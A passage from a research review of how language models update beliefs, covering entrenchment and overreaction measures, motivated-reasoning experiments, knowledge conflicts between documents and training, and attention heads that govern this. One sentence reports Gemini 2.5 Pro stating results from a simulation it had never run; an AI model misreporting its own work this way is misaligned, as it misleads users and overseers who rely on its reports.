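For the unbiased reader who starts at 0.8 and opens one study, movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.028. The biased reader's belief moves by only 0.018 while its uncertainty falls by 0.045, an excess of −0.027, so it becomes more confident than the movement justifies. A reader who doubles the weight of all evidence has an excess of +0.036. The statistic is especially useful for long reasoning traces, where a model's belief may swing back and forth and end near its starting point, leaving little change for the regression to detect.

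Measurement error can distort both measures. Error in the prior pushes the slope down. If a model's recorded prior is too high by chance, its belief will probably appear to fall even when it hasn't changed. Suppose the real priors vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. A faultless reader then gets a slope of −0.2, which looks like strong overreaction. The biased reader, whose true slope is 0.15, gets −0.08 and seems to have the opposite bias. This is a real concern for He and colleagues' test, because another model reads the text and assigns the probabilities, which adds its own errors. Errors in both the prior and posterior readings also inflate movement, by 0.02 in this example.

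With language models, the experimenter can easily remedy this by measuring the prior twice in separate conversations, using one measurement to predict the change and the other to calculate it. Independent errors in the two measurements then no longer create a slope where none exists, although they still shrink a real one, from 0.15 to 0.12 in the example.

An overconfident prior also pushes the slope down, because evidence on average corrects the overconfidence. The martingale property concerns the updates readers expect under their own probabilities, while the regression averages over the evidence they actually get. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to claims that are true 70 percent of the time, and 0.1 to claims that are true 30 percent of the time. If it weighs evidence perfectly, one study per claim with a likelihood ratio of 3 gives a slope of −0.05, and conclusive evidence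 gives −0.5.

An underconfident prior has the reverse effect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to claims that are true 90 percent of the time, and 0.3 to claims that are true 10 percent of the time. Even if it weighs the same studies correctly, its slope is 0.22, which is larger than the biased reader's 0.15. A positive slope therefore isn't evidence of entrenchment until someone has checked the priors against the truth. An experimenter who invents the studies can avoid the problem by drawing their findings at the rate the model's own prior implies, so that a model with a prior of 0.8 gets a favourable result 65 percent of the time.

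A model's belief can also drift when it has read nothing new. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A test that compares a model's answers before and after it reads a document therefore needs a control run in which the model answers twice with no document in between.

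### Can predictable movement be rational?

People often know in advance which way their views will change, and Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that this can be rational. For example, a student choosing between two universities with different philosophical fashions can guess which opinions each would produce. Standard Bayesian theory implies that such predictable changes are irrational, whatever the student's background beliefs or trust in particular people. Dorst attributes this to the theory's implicit assumption that rational people are always sure what their evidence supports.

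In Dorst's example, you see a word with some letters missing and have to judge whether any English word fits. Finding one settles the question, but if you don't find one, there may be no such word or you may have missed it, and it isn't obvious how much your failure should count. Suppose half of these puzzles have a solution, so your confidence starts at 0.5, and you find half of the solutions. Under standard theory, your confidence rises to 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise falls to one third, which averages 0.5. Dorst thinks you can rationally stay closer to 0.5 after failing. If you fall only to 0.45, the average is 0.59, so your confidence that words exist rises predictably over many puzzles, even though you still expect each search to make you more accurate. Confirmation bias could work the same way if your beliefs make it easier to spot flaws in the arguments against them than in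 the arguments for them.

Dorst's defence is weakest on how long the ambiguity can last. Someone who has done a thousand puzzles knows roughly how often they miss a word, so a failed search becomes ordinary evidence with a known strength. Experimenters can measure a language model's miss rate directly and put it in the prompt. If the model kept drifting even then, Dorst's defence would be much less convincing. Without such a check, a positive slope shows a departure from standard Bayesian updating, but we would need a further argument to call that departure a fault.

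### Separating the wish from the expectation

None of these measures distinguishes an expected conclusion from a welcome one. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, held people's expectations constant while the answers they wanted varied. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each gave a median guess, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from one of two sources chosen at random, True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

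By a participant's own account, "higher" and "lower" were equally likely from either source. The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the question of which source sent it, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Extra weight for agreeing evidence can't matter, because any weight times zero is zero. Neglecting or overusing the prior affects both messages alike. Only an added term for the wish can separate them:

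*posterior log-odds of True News = prior log-odds + 0 + susceptibility × difference in appeal*

The susceptibility is zero for someone unaffected by their wishes. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) builds a similar model by adding the value of a belief to Bayesian inference.

On nine political topics, participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A replication a year later confirmed the main results. Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. People who guess too high often wanted a high answer, and Fake News messages wrongly say that the answer is higher still.

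Thaler thinks that earlier experiments with welcome and unwelcome news disagreed because ordinary underreaction to evidence obscured the effect. An uninformative message removes that problem, so the 9 points are good evidence of a real but moderate influence. The design depends on people reporting their medians well, but Thaler found that skewed or misreported guesses were unlikely to explain the result. Familiarity is harder to exclude, since a Republican who has often heard that crime rose under Obama may find "higher" easier to believe without wanting it to be true.

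The same procedure would work on a language model. An experimenter could ask it for a median estimate of how many points small classes add to test scores, once as the union head and once as the school treasurer, and tell it each time that the true figure is higher than its estimate. A model that relies only on its expectations should rate the message as equally credible in both roles.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, object that real news almost never takes this form. They draw on Little's formal treatment in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025) to explain why ordinary news is hard to use. Someone who is sure of a claim because they want it to be true responds to new evidence much like someone who is sure for good reasons. An experimenter who knows both the prior and the posterior still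 can't judge the update without knowing how the person interpreted the evidence. Low ratings of a hostile source don't help, because people may also rate a source low to protect a belief they want to be true. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people who care about only one core belief but also distort beliefs connected to it, such as how accurate a test is.

Little and Nunnari therefore test whether the order of information matters. Order shouldn't change the final belief of a reader who follows Bayes' rule, but a wish can distort how someone reads evidence only if they already have the wish when they read it. They showed participants real US ballot propositions with reasons for or against them, and varied whether participants learned which party's politicians backed a proposition before or after reading the reasons. Endorsements from a participant's own party had more than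 twice the influence of a favourable reason, and participants rated reasons that fitted the endorsement as more persuasive. But it made no difference whether the endorsement came first, so participants seem to have treated it as information about the proposition.

In a second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Beliefs reported during the reading accounted for about half of the extra effect of knowing one's side from the start, so some of the distortion happened as people took in the information. Participants began with no stake in the proposition, only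 an assigned task, which is closer to a model's assigned role than to a personal wish.

An order test on a language model needs one more control, a neutral instruction of the same length moved between the same two places in the prompt. This would show how much of the effect is due to position alone.

The table lists what the three hypotheses predict. The last column, "neither", describes a reader who uses the prior properly, but the hypothesis also covers errors that can look like the other two. For example, readers may forget how their opinion of a source depended on their opinion of the claim. This makes them favour evidence they expected, but the effect should shrink when they see all the documents together. The coherence shifts that Simon and Read describe also favour the emerging conclusion, but they should not affect ratings collected before a conclusion starts to emerge.

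| | Expectation-driven salience | Motivated avoidance | Neither: proper use of a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Higher for expected findings, even unwelcome ones | Lower for unwelcome findings, even expected ones | Lower for unexpected findings if the source's reliability is uncertain, and equal if it is known |
| Updating | More weight for expected evidence, and no tilt in Thaler's median test | More weight for welcome evidence, including a tilt in the median test | Equal weights, and no predictable movement if the prior is well calibrated |
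| Search | Starts from the expected answer, even a dreaded one | Passes over likely bad news and stops soon after good news | Favours whatever is most likely to change the answer, with little preference for either side |
| Response to surprise | Less weight than the likelihood ratio warrants | Depends on whether the surprise is pleasant | Full weight, so the probability moves further than after expected evidence of equal strength |

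## Whether models cling to a prior or overreact to new data

Two research groups applied the predictable-movement test to language models and got opposite results. One found that the models' beliefs drifted further in the direction they already leaned, and the other found that beliefs moved too far each time new results came in. Both may be right, because the models that drifted received no new information while reasoning, whereas the models that overreacted received new measurements every round.

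### Thinking with nothing new to read

He and colleagues gave six models three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite counterarguments. The rest asked the model to act as a senior reviewer for a machine-learning conference and decide from a paper's abstract and reviews whether to accept it. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all date from spring 2025 or earlier.

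Each model reasoned in writing, and GPT-4o scored every step from 0 to 1 for how strongly the text supported the claim. He and colleagues then calculated the slope for a single step of reasoning. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, and the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Even small slopes compound over repeated steps. If the slope stayed constant for ten steps and 0.5 were the neutral point, a belief of 0.6 would rise to 0.64 at the forecasting rate and to 0.77 at the r/ChangeMyView rate.

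Instructions made little difference. The average slope was 0.072 with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with a prompt that encouraged the model to stick to its first view. All three negative slopes came from models given the stick-to-your-view prompt, even though entrenchment should have been strongest there. Debate didn't reliably remove the drift. When He and colleagues had two copies of a model debate opposite sides, 12 of 18 slopes were negative in the forecasting debates and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero, but all 18 were positive in the paper-review debates.

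These experiments measure how reasoning changes a model's initial judgment, an effect Kuhn and Lao also suspected in the death-penalty experiment. They reveal little about how models weigh evidence, because the models receive no new evidence after they start reasoning. A positive slope can even be harmless if the model merely started out too cautious, and written reasoning does often start tentatively and end with a firm conclusion.

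The forecasts give some reason to doubt the harmless explanation that the models merely started too cautiously. If so, the drift should have improved their forecasts. He and colleagues scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Set-ups with a slope near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a slope around 0.04 did worse. But this is a correlation across set-ups, and it doesn't take the sign of the slope into account. He and colleagues found no such link for paper reviews, and r/ChangeMyView has no right answers to check against.

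Random errors by the judge push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive slopes. Two human raters who repeated part of the judge's work agreed with it fairly well, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

### A stream of fresh measurements

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan laboratory experiments. In one task, a model had to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model chose five combinations and then received their real results from a published dataset.

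A belief in this study is the probability that a particular ligand or solvent belongs to the best combination. Akke and colleagues estimated these probabilities by using GPT-5-mini to extract them from the model's reasoning, and by using a formula to infer them from the combinations the model chose. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

On the six datasets where Akke and colleagues could measure beliefs, the models overreacted in every round. The slope was negative, and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The first update was about three times as large as later ones, as if the first few results had replaced most of the model's prior beliefs. The researchers conclude that entrenchment can't explain the models' behavior.

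Their result is more trustworthy than a raw negative slope because they corrected for measurement error, using the belief from the previous round as a second reading of the prior. To check the correction, they simulated an agent that followed Bayes' rule perfectly and added noise to the readings of its beliefs. The simulated agent's slope was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it.

The overreaction persisted when Akke and colleagues disguised the task as a choice among cars, animals and trees, with options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so chemical knowledge can't explain it there. This matters because an overconfident prior also produces a negative slope, and a model trained on some chemistry could easily have such a prior.

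The correction removes only random error. If the judge treats a model's current favourite as close to certain, every change of favourite will still look like a large change in belief. Inferring beliefs from choices has a similar weakness, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar solvent just to learn about it will seem to have changed its mind. Neither problem seems to invalidate the results, since the judge often gave substantial probability to options the model hadn't chosen, and the models tried few unfamiliar combinations.

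The models kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tested, even though 92 percent of their reasoning traces mentioned exploring. Akke and colleagues then removed the table of past results from the prompt but left the models a statistical tool that had learned from the same data. The models' choices became much more exploratory. The researchers concluded that the models had been relying on whatever data was in the prompt, which they call "context-stickiness".

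A model that overreacts to new data on average can still cling to a particular prior. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand for one of the reactions, with or without reasoning. A model that rarely tests an option gets few results that could correct a bad prior about it, even if it overreacts to the results it does get.

The most plausible explanation for the difference between these results and those of He and colleagues is that models follow the text in their context. They build on their own opening thoughts when those make up most of the text, and follow new results when the text includes them. Measurement error can't explain the difference. But the two studies also used different models and different kinds of belief, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same model.

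### Evidence that overturns an earlier answer

Models don't always overreact to new evidence. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested nine models on conversations about invented things, so that knowledge from training couldn't help. A conversation might state that Kitylus are normally deraw and that Atool is a Kitylu, and ask whether Atool is deraw. New facts then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". A program works out the correct answer from the rules.

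Sadhu and colleagues examined turns after a model had answered "yes". Some of the new facts supported that answer and others defeated it, for example by making Atool an exception. The *bias gap* is the model's accuracy on supporting facts minus its accuracy on defeating ones. They tested ten configurations, including one model both with and without extended thinking, on *default reasoning*, which involves general rules with exceptions, and *inheritance reasoning*, which involves properties passed down a hierarchy of categories. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 cases where they could test it.

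The table gives the gap in percentage points for some of the models. The last column shows how often a model kept its first answer to a default problem even though the correct answer had changed.

| Model | Gap, default | Gap, inheritance | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 | 3% |
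| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 | 12% |

GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5 percent of the facts that defeated its "yes" on default problems. This could reflect severe confirmation bias, but the measure can't distinguish that from ignoring new facts or favoring "yes". A model that ignored every fact and repeated its previous answer would score 100 percent after supporting facts, which leave the right answer unchanged, and zero after defeating facts, which change it. A model that always said "yes" would get the same scores. To separate these explanations, Sadhu and colleagues would need turns on which the model had said "no" and a new fact made "yes" correct, and their comparison doesn't include any.

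On default problems, the models also had to say whether each fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening, but answered the main question correctly on only 20 percent of those turns. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85 and 15 percent. Both models could usually identify contrary evidence as weakening the claim, so the failure came later, when they had to use that evidence to answer the main question. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation in which models fail to detect contrary evidence.

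The labels depended on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label before the answer instead of after it, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in spotting weakening facts fell from 97 to 26 percent. The bias gap of Qwen3-32B without extended thinking rose from 67 to 82 points, and one Gemma model's gap on default problems rose from zero to 26 points. Answering the main question first apparently made the models work through the rules, which helped them choose the right label.

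Extended thinking nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap on default problems. Reasoning before answering doesn't always remove the gap, since GPT-5-mini also does this and had a gap of 67 points. GPT-5-mini was slow to revise, but when the truth had changed, it almost always gave up its first answer by the end.

Some models also made the opposite mistake of changing their answers in response to irrelevant facts. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 percent of the facts that concerned an unrelated branch of the family tree. The same model can therefore resist relevant evidence and still be swayed by irrelevant evidence.

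### Following Bayes' rule and judging evidence

A model can update incorrectly because it misjudges the evidence or because it miscalculates the posterior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested only the calculation. They invented families of proteins and gave models the prior probability of each family, the exact probability of every measurement, and the results of up to six experiments.

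Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent that also chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

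Filbry and colleagues also built a version with no exact formula, so solving it requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but, without a way to run code, reported results from one it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

Current models can weigh evidence correctly when someone tells them how strong it is. Real documents don't come with likelihood ratios, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the strength for themselves. Each case poses a biological claim, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model estimates the probability that the claim is true after reading no results, then one result, and so on up to sixteen. The results come from related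 experiments, such as the same drug in different cells, and a separate real experiment determines whether the claim is true.

Every model moved in the right direction on average, up after supporting results and down after contrary ones. To check the size of these moves, Igoe and colleagues compared each change in log-odds with how much more often the claims turned out to be true. They summarised the comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the changes are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but also overreacted. After training that rewarded accurate probabilities, Qwen3-30B reached 0.89, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

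These figures somewhat exaggerate the overreaction, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. They sampled each probability only once, so some of the movement is random, and they left out updates of exactly zero, which are common in models that favour round numbers. But random sampling can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Qwen3-30B that they retrained to output a probability directly, without sampling, still had a slope of 0.41.

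Claude Opus 5's individual updates were too large, but many of them cancelled out, so after sixteen results its odds had moved toward the truth by a factor of only about 1.4 on average.

Igoe and colleagues also ran a version of the opposed-studies test. They took a supporting result, reversed its effect to make a contrary one, and showed the model each result alone and then both together. If a model is consistent, the shift in its log-odds from seeing both results should equal the sum of the shifts from seeing each alone. The combined shift was off by a factor of 5.7 in the odds for Qwen3-30B without reasoning, 1.4 for Claude Opus 5 and only 1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that some models combine conflicting evidence erratically, but not whether they favour the result that agrees with them, because the measure doesn't include the direction of the error.

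The order of the evidence mattered less. Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result among nine neutral ones and varied its position. Qwen3-30B without reasoning gave the result more weight when it came first, raising the odds by an extra 17 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear preference, and Claude Opus 5 gave it slightly less weight when it came first, by about 6 percent in the odds. A reader who forms an opinion early and defends it should favour what comes first, and the newer models showed no sign of this here. A harder test would include strong evidence on both sides, because neutral results don't challenge an opinion the model has already formed.

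In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues found that rough, non-Bayesian updates often led to better results on a task than exact Bayesian ones. They infer that the models' own assumptions about the world were wrong. If a model's estimate of how strong the evidence is is wrong, applying Bayes' rule exactly can give worse results than a rough update.

### Equal estimates that respond differently

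Two people can both think a coin is fair, one after two tosses and the other after two thousand. Three heads in a row should change the first person's estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, point out that a model's current estimate likewise doesn't reveal how much evidence it is based on, and devised a way to measure that.

They told a model about earlier tosses of a coin, added *m* new tosses and asked for an estimate of how often the coin lands heads. By repeating this with different proportions of heads in the old and new tosses, they could fit a line:

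*estimate = constant + a × old proportion of heads + S × new proportion of heads*

*weight of the old evidence = m × a / S*

The weight is the number of new tosses that would influence the model as much as the old evidence does. For an ideal reader, 64 old tosses have a weight of 64. A model overreacts to new data if it gives them a lower weight, and clings to its prior if it gives them a higher one.

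Li and colleagues presented the same 64 tosses either as a full list of heads and tails or as a one-line summary of the totals. Nine open models weighted the list as if it contained between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary as if it contained between 9 and 151. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 38 for the list and 151 for the summary. If the old tosses were 75 percent heads and 16 new ones were 25 percent heads, the estimated chance of heads should fall from about 0.74 to 0.65. With Qwen3.8-27B's weights, it would fall to 0.60 after the list but only to 0.70 after the summary. The same model would therefore seem to overreact to new data or cling to its prior depending on the format of the old tosses.

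Larger models were no more accurate than small ones. The wording of the question also mattered. Li and colleagues asked the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 two questions with the same correct answer. The model gave the summary as much weight as 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, and as much as 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

Li and colleagues think these models form a new estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. The weight they give the evidence therefore depends on what they recover from the text. To test this, Li and colleagues inserted a belief directly into a model's internal activations, with no text to support it. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the inserted belief survived a neutral paragraph about a library, but sixteen new tosses erased most of it. Beliefs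 based on a real list of tosses held up much better. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the inserted belief lasted about as well as a real one, so the account may not apply to every model design.

Reasoning again made a large difference. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should get, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both formats about the right weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the list.

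### How the method of asking decides the result

The answer format can also determine whether a model appears to cling to its prior or overreact. Suppose a model's confidence in a claim drops from 0.95 to 0.6 after it reads about an exception. In the conversations that Sadhu and colleagues designed, it would say "yes" both times and count as having refused to revise. On the scale that Igoe and colleagues use, the same drop cuts the odds by a factor of almost 13, which could well count as an overreaction. Such a partial change would also explain why a model labels a fact as weakening the claim and then repeats its answer. Asking for probabilities in those conversations would show whether this happens.

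Measurements of updating also depend on whether the prior and the posterior come from the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above different thresholds. When they asked in separate conversations, the probabilities contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma-4-31B. Separate conversations therefore add noise, which an experimenter can average out by asking repeatedly. Using a single conversation may bias a model toward the number it has already given, and repetition won't remove that bias.

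These experiments suggest that models lean toward their prior when they think without new input, or when new evidence requires them to reverse a plain yes or no. They lean away from it when they receive new results and the experimenter tracks probabilities. Writing out the evidence and doing the calculation brings them closer to the right answer in both cases. A model that overreacts could still show confirmation bias, by giving all evidence too much weight but giving more to the evidence it agrees with.

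None of these experiments measures that difference cleanly, but Igoe and colleagues have published predictions that could be used to start measuring it. Someone could sort the results by whether they agreed with the model's prior belief, then compare the size of the model's updates in each group with how often the claims proved true.

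## When a document contradicts what the model learned in training

Experiments with invented creatures and proteins avoid the influence of what a model learned in training, but that influence is present in most real questions. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. A model reading those results often already has an answer from its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. Since at least 2021, researchers have tested what happens when a document contradicts that answer, and their early results seemed to disagree.

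### Altered passages and fluent ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name throughout. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. They tested T5, an early language model, after training it to answer questions from a passage, and kept only the questions it had answered correctly from the original text. A version trained on search queries still gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and a version trained on news questions up to 75 percent. Larger models gave the original answer more often. Among answers to familiar questions that matched either the original name or its replacement, the share matching the original rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as T5 grew from 60 million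 to 11 billion parameters.

The passages used in training also mattered, apparently because T5 learned from them how much to rely on a passage. T5 ignored altered passages more often if it had trained on search results that frequently lacked the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the original answer's share on familiar questions fell from 27 to 2 percent.

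*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models trained to read many passages at once rarely answered from memory. They did so in under 3.6 percent of cases on one set of questions and 8.5 percent on another.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, 2023) suspected that the altered passages were unconvincing. In one, London had replaced Washington, D.C. as the US capital, but the text still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers then had ChatGPT write fluent passages from scratch to support the wrong answer. The same models that had resisted the altered passages mostly accepted the fluent ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its own answer 3.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 8.9 percent of the time after reading two passages that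 contradicted that answer.

Xie and colleagues then gave the models one passage supporting their original answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT now kept its answer 43 percent of the time and GPT-4 65 percent, which the researchers called a strong confirmation bias. But if the passages were equally convincing, they should have cancelled out, as with the two opposed class-size studies, and each model should have kept its answer nearly every time. By that standard, the figures are too low. The order of the passages also mattered a great deal for some models. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came last.

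Adding a third passage tests for bias better, because it shows how much an extra passage supporting either side changes the answers. The table converts the published percentages to log-odds.

| Model and questions | Shift from an extra agreeing passage | Shift from an extra disagreeing passage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 1.0 | 1.0 |
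| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On PopQA, passages that agreed with the model's belief had about three times as much effect as passages that disagreed, which fits belief-consistent weighing. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps to answer, the two effects were equal. This is only a rough measure of weight, because the percentages pool many questions and some of the extra passages came from human writers rather than ChatGPT. Still, if the model generally favoured agreeing evidence, the difference should have appeared on both sets.

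*ClashEval* (2024) separates cases where only the model was right from cases where only the document was right. Six models kept their correct answers much more often (21 to 59 percent of the time) than their wrong ones (4 to 7 percent). When only the model was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 61 percent of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31 percent of the time. The models may have had good reason to keep correct answers more often, either because they were more confident in them or because the wrong documents were less believable.

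### What the request asks for

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the earlier studies disagreed because they put models in different situations. If a model sees only one document, the document's quality matters most. If the model's own answer is also an option, how well it knows the fact matters most. An instruction about which source to use outweighs both.

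To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 PopQA questions and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Each model saw a plain false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model's own answer was already in the conversation, and the user said that a new source contradicted it. In a further test on 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often, in percent, the models followed the false sentence.

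| Model | Sentence alone, well-known subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

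When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer every time. The change of instruction shifted the results for Claude and GPT-5.5 by more than 90 points, so their first answers can't be a good measure of belief. A person who reads "The director is David Nutter. Who is the director?" may well assume the question is about the sentence. Claude and GPT-5.5 seem to have read the question in much the same way, while remaining able to give the answers they learned in training.

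Bayes' rule also predicts greater resistance on well-known subjects. A source that multiplies the odds by 3 should overturn a weak belief more easily than a strong one. The model's earlier answer was in the conversation for both obscure and well-known subjects, so it can't explain the difference between them. But that answer and the announcement that a source disagreed may each have contributed to the overall resistance.

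In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied both the task and the document. Some tasks only required copying a sentence from a passage, while others required answering from the passage, from the model's own knowledge, or from both. The passages agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the cause given was the planet's gravity in a plausible contradiction and a dance party in an absurd one.

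Contradictions hardly affected copying, but they lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy when it had to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an absurd contradiction, and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. When it had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd contradictions than with agreeing passages, so its own knowledge interfered with that task.

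The discrepancy between the 33.7 percent and GPT-5.5's success at ignoring false sentences when told to may come from how Sun and colleagues designed their test. Their questions had more than one defensible answer, and their plausible passages came from real documents. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the model's earlier answer, so some of the errors may have been reasonable revisions, although the instructions did not allow them.

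Repeating a passage made models rely on it about as much as adding an explanation did, and sometimes more. This is hard to justify as a response to evidence, since a second copy adds no new evidence.

### Where the choice happens inside the model

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposes that some attention heads in the later layers (*memory heads*) carry information learned in training, while others (*context heads*) carry information from the prompt. A conflict arises when the two kinds of information meet. Removing selected heads raised the use of memory by 44.0 percent, and removing others raised the use of context by 38.5 percent.

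Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that this division of labour doesn't always hold when the document changes. They gave Gemma, a small Google model, a false statement about a country's capital, either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage, and then asked it for the capital. They picked out the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after the single sentence. Removing two of these heads lowered that probability after the passage. For one of these two, removal raised the probability by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

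A head can switch roles like this because it works on whatever the earlier layers have produced. If a passage repeatedly links a country to a false capital, earlier layers may already have mixed that capital into the numbers for the country's name. A head that normally copies a remembered fact from that name would then copy the false one. Li and colleagues call it *superposition* when the same head contributes to both memory and context.

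This also explains why the effects of interventions aren't additive. With a coherent passage, removing the best head raised the correct capital's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing ten raised it only to 0.14, probably because each removal changed the input to later heads. Li and colleagues got better results by running the model twice, recording the outputs of reliable heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second.

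In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts with the same document and question, one telling it to ignore the document and the other to follow only the document. They then replaced the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token with those recorded under the opposite instruction. The model switched to the answer that fit the opposite instruction, but the document's answer didn't become likely until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to select whether to use the document or what the model learned in training, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from that source.

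At layer 16, Minder and colleagues found a single direction that carries this setting. If *h* is the list of numbers for the last token and *u* is a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces the part of *h* that lies along *u*:

*new h = h − (u · h)u + cu*

Setting *c* to 6 makes the model follow the document, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory. With these settings and no written instruction, the model got both answers right for 83 percent of question pairs, compared with 95 percent with the instruction. The same direction worked for 73 percent of pairs in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which was not trained on the task. Gemma-2 and Mistral models have similar directions.

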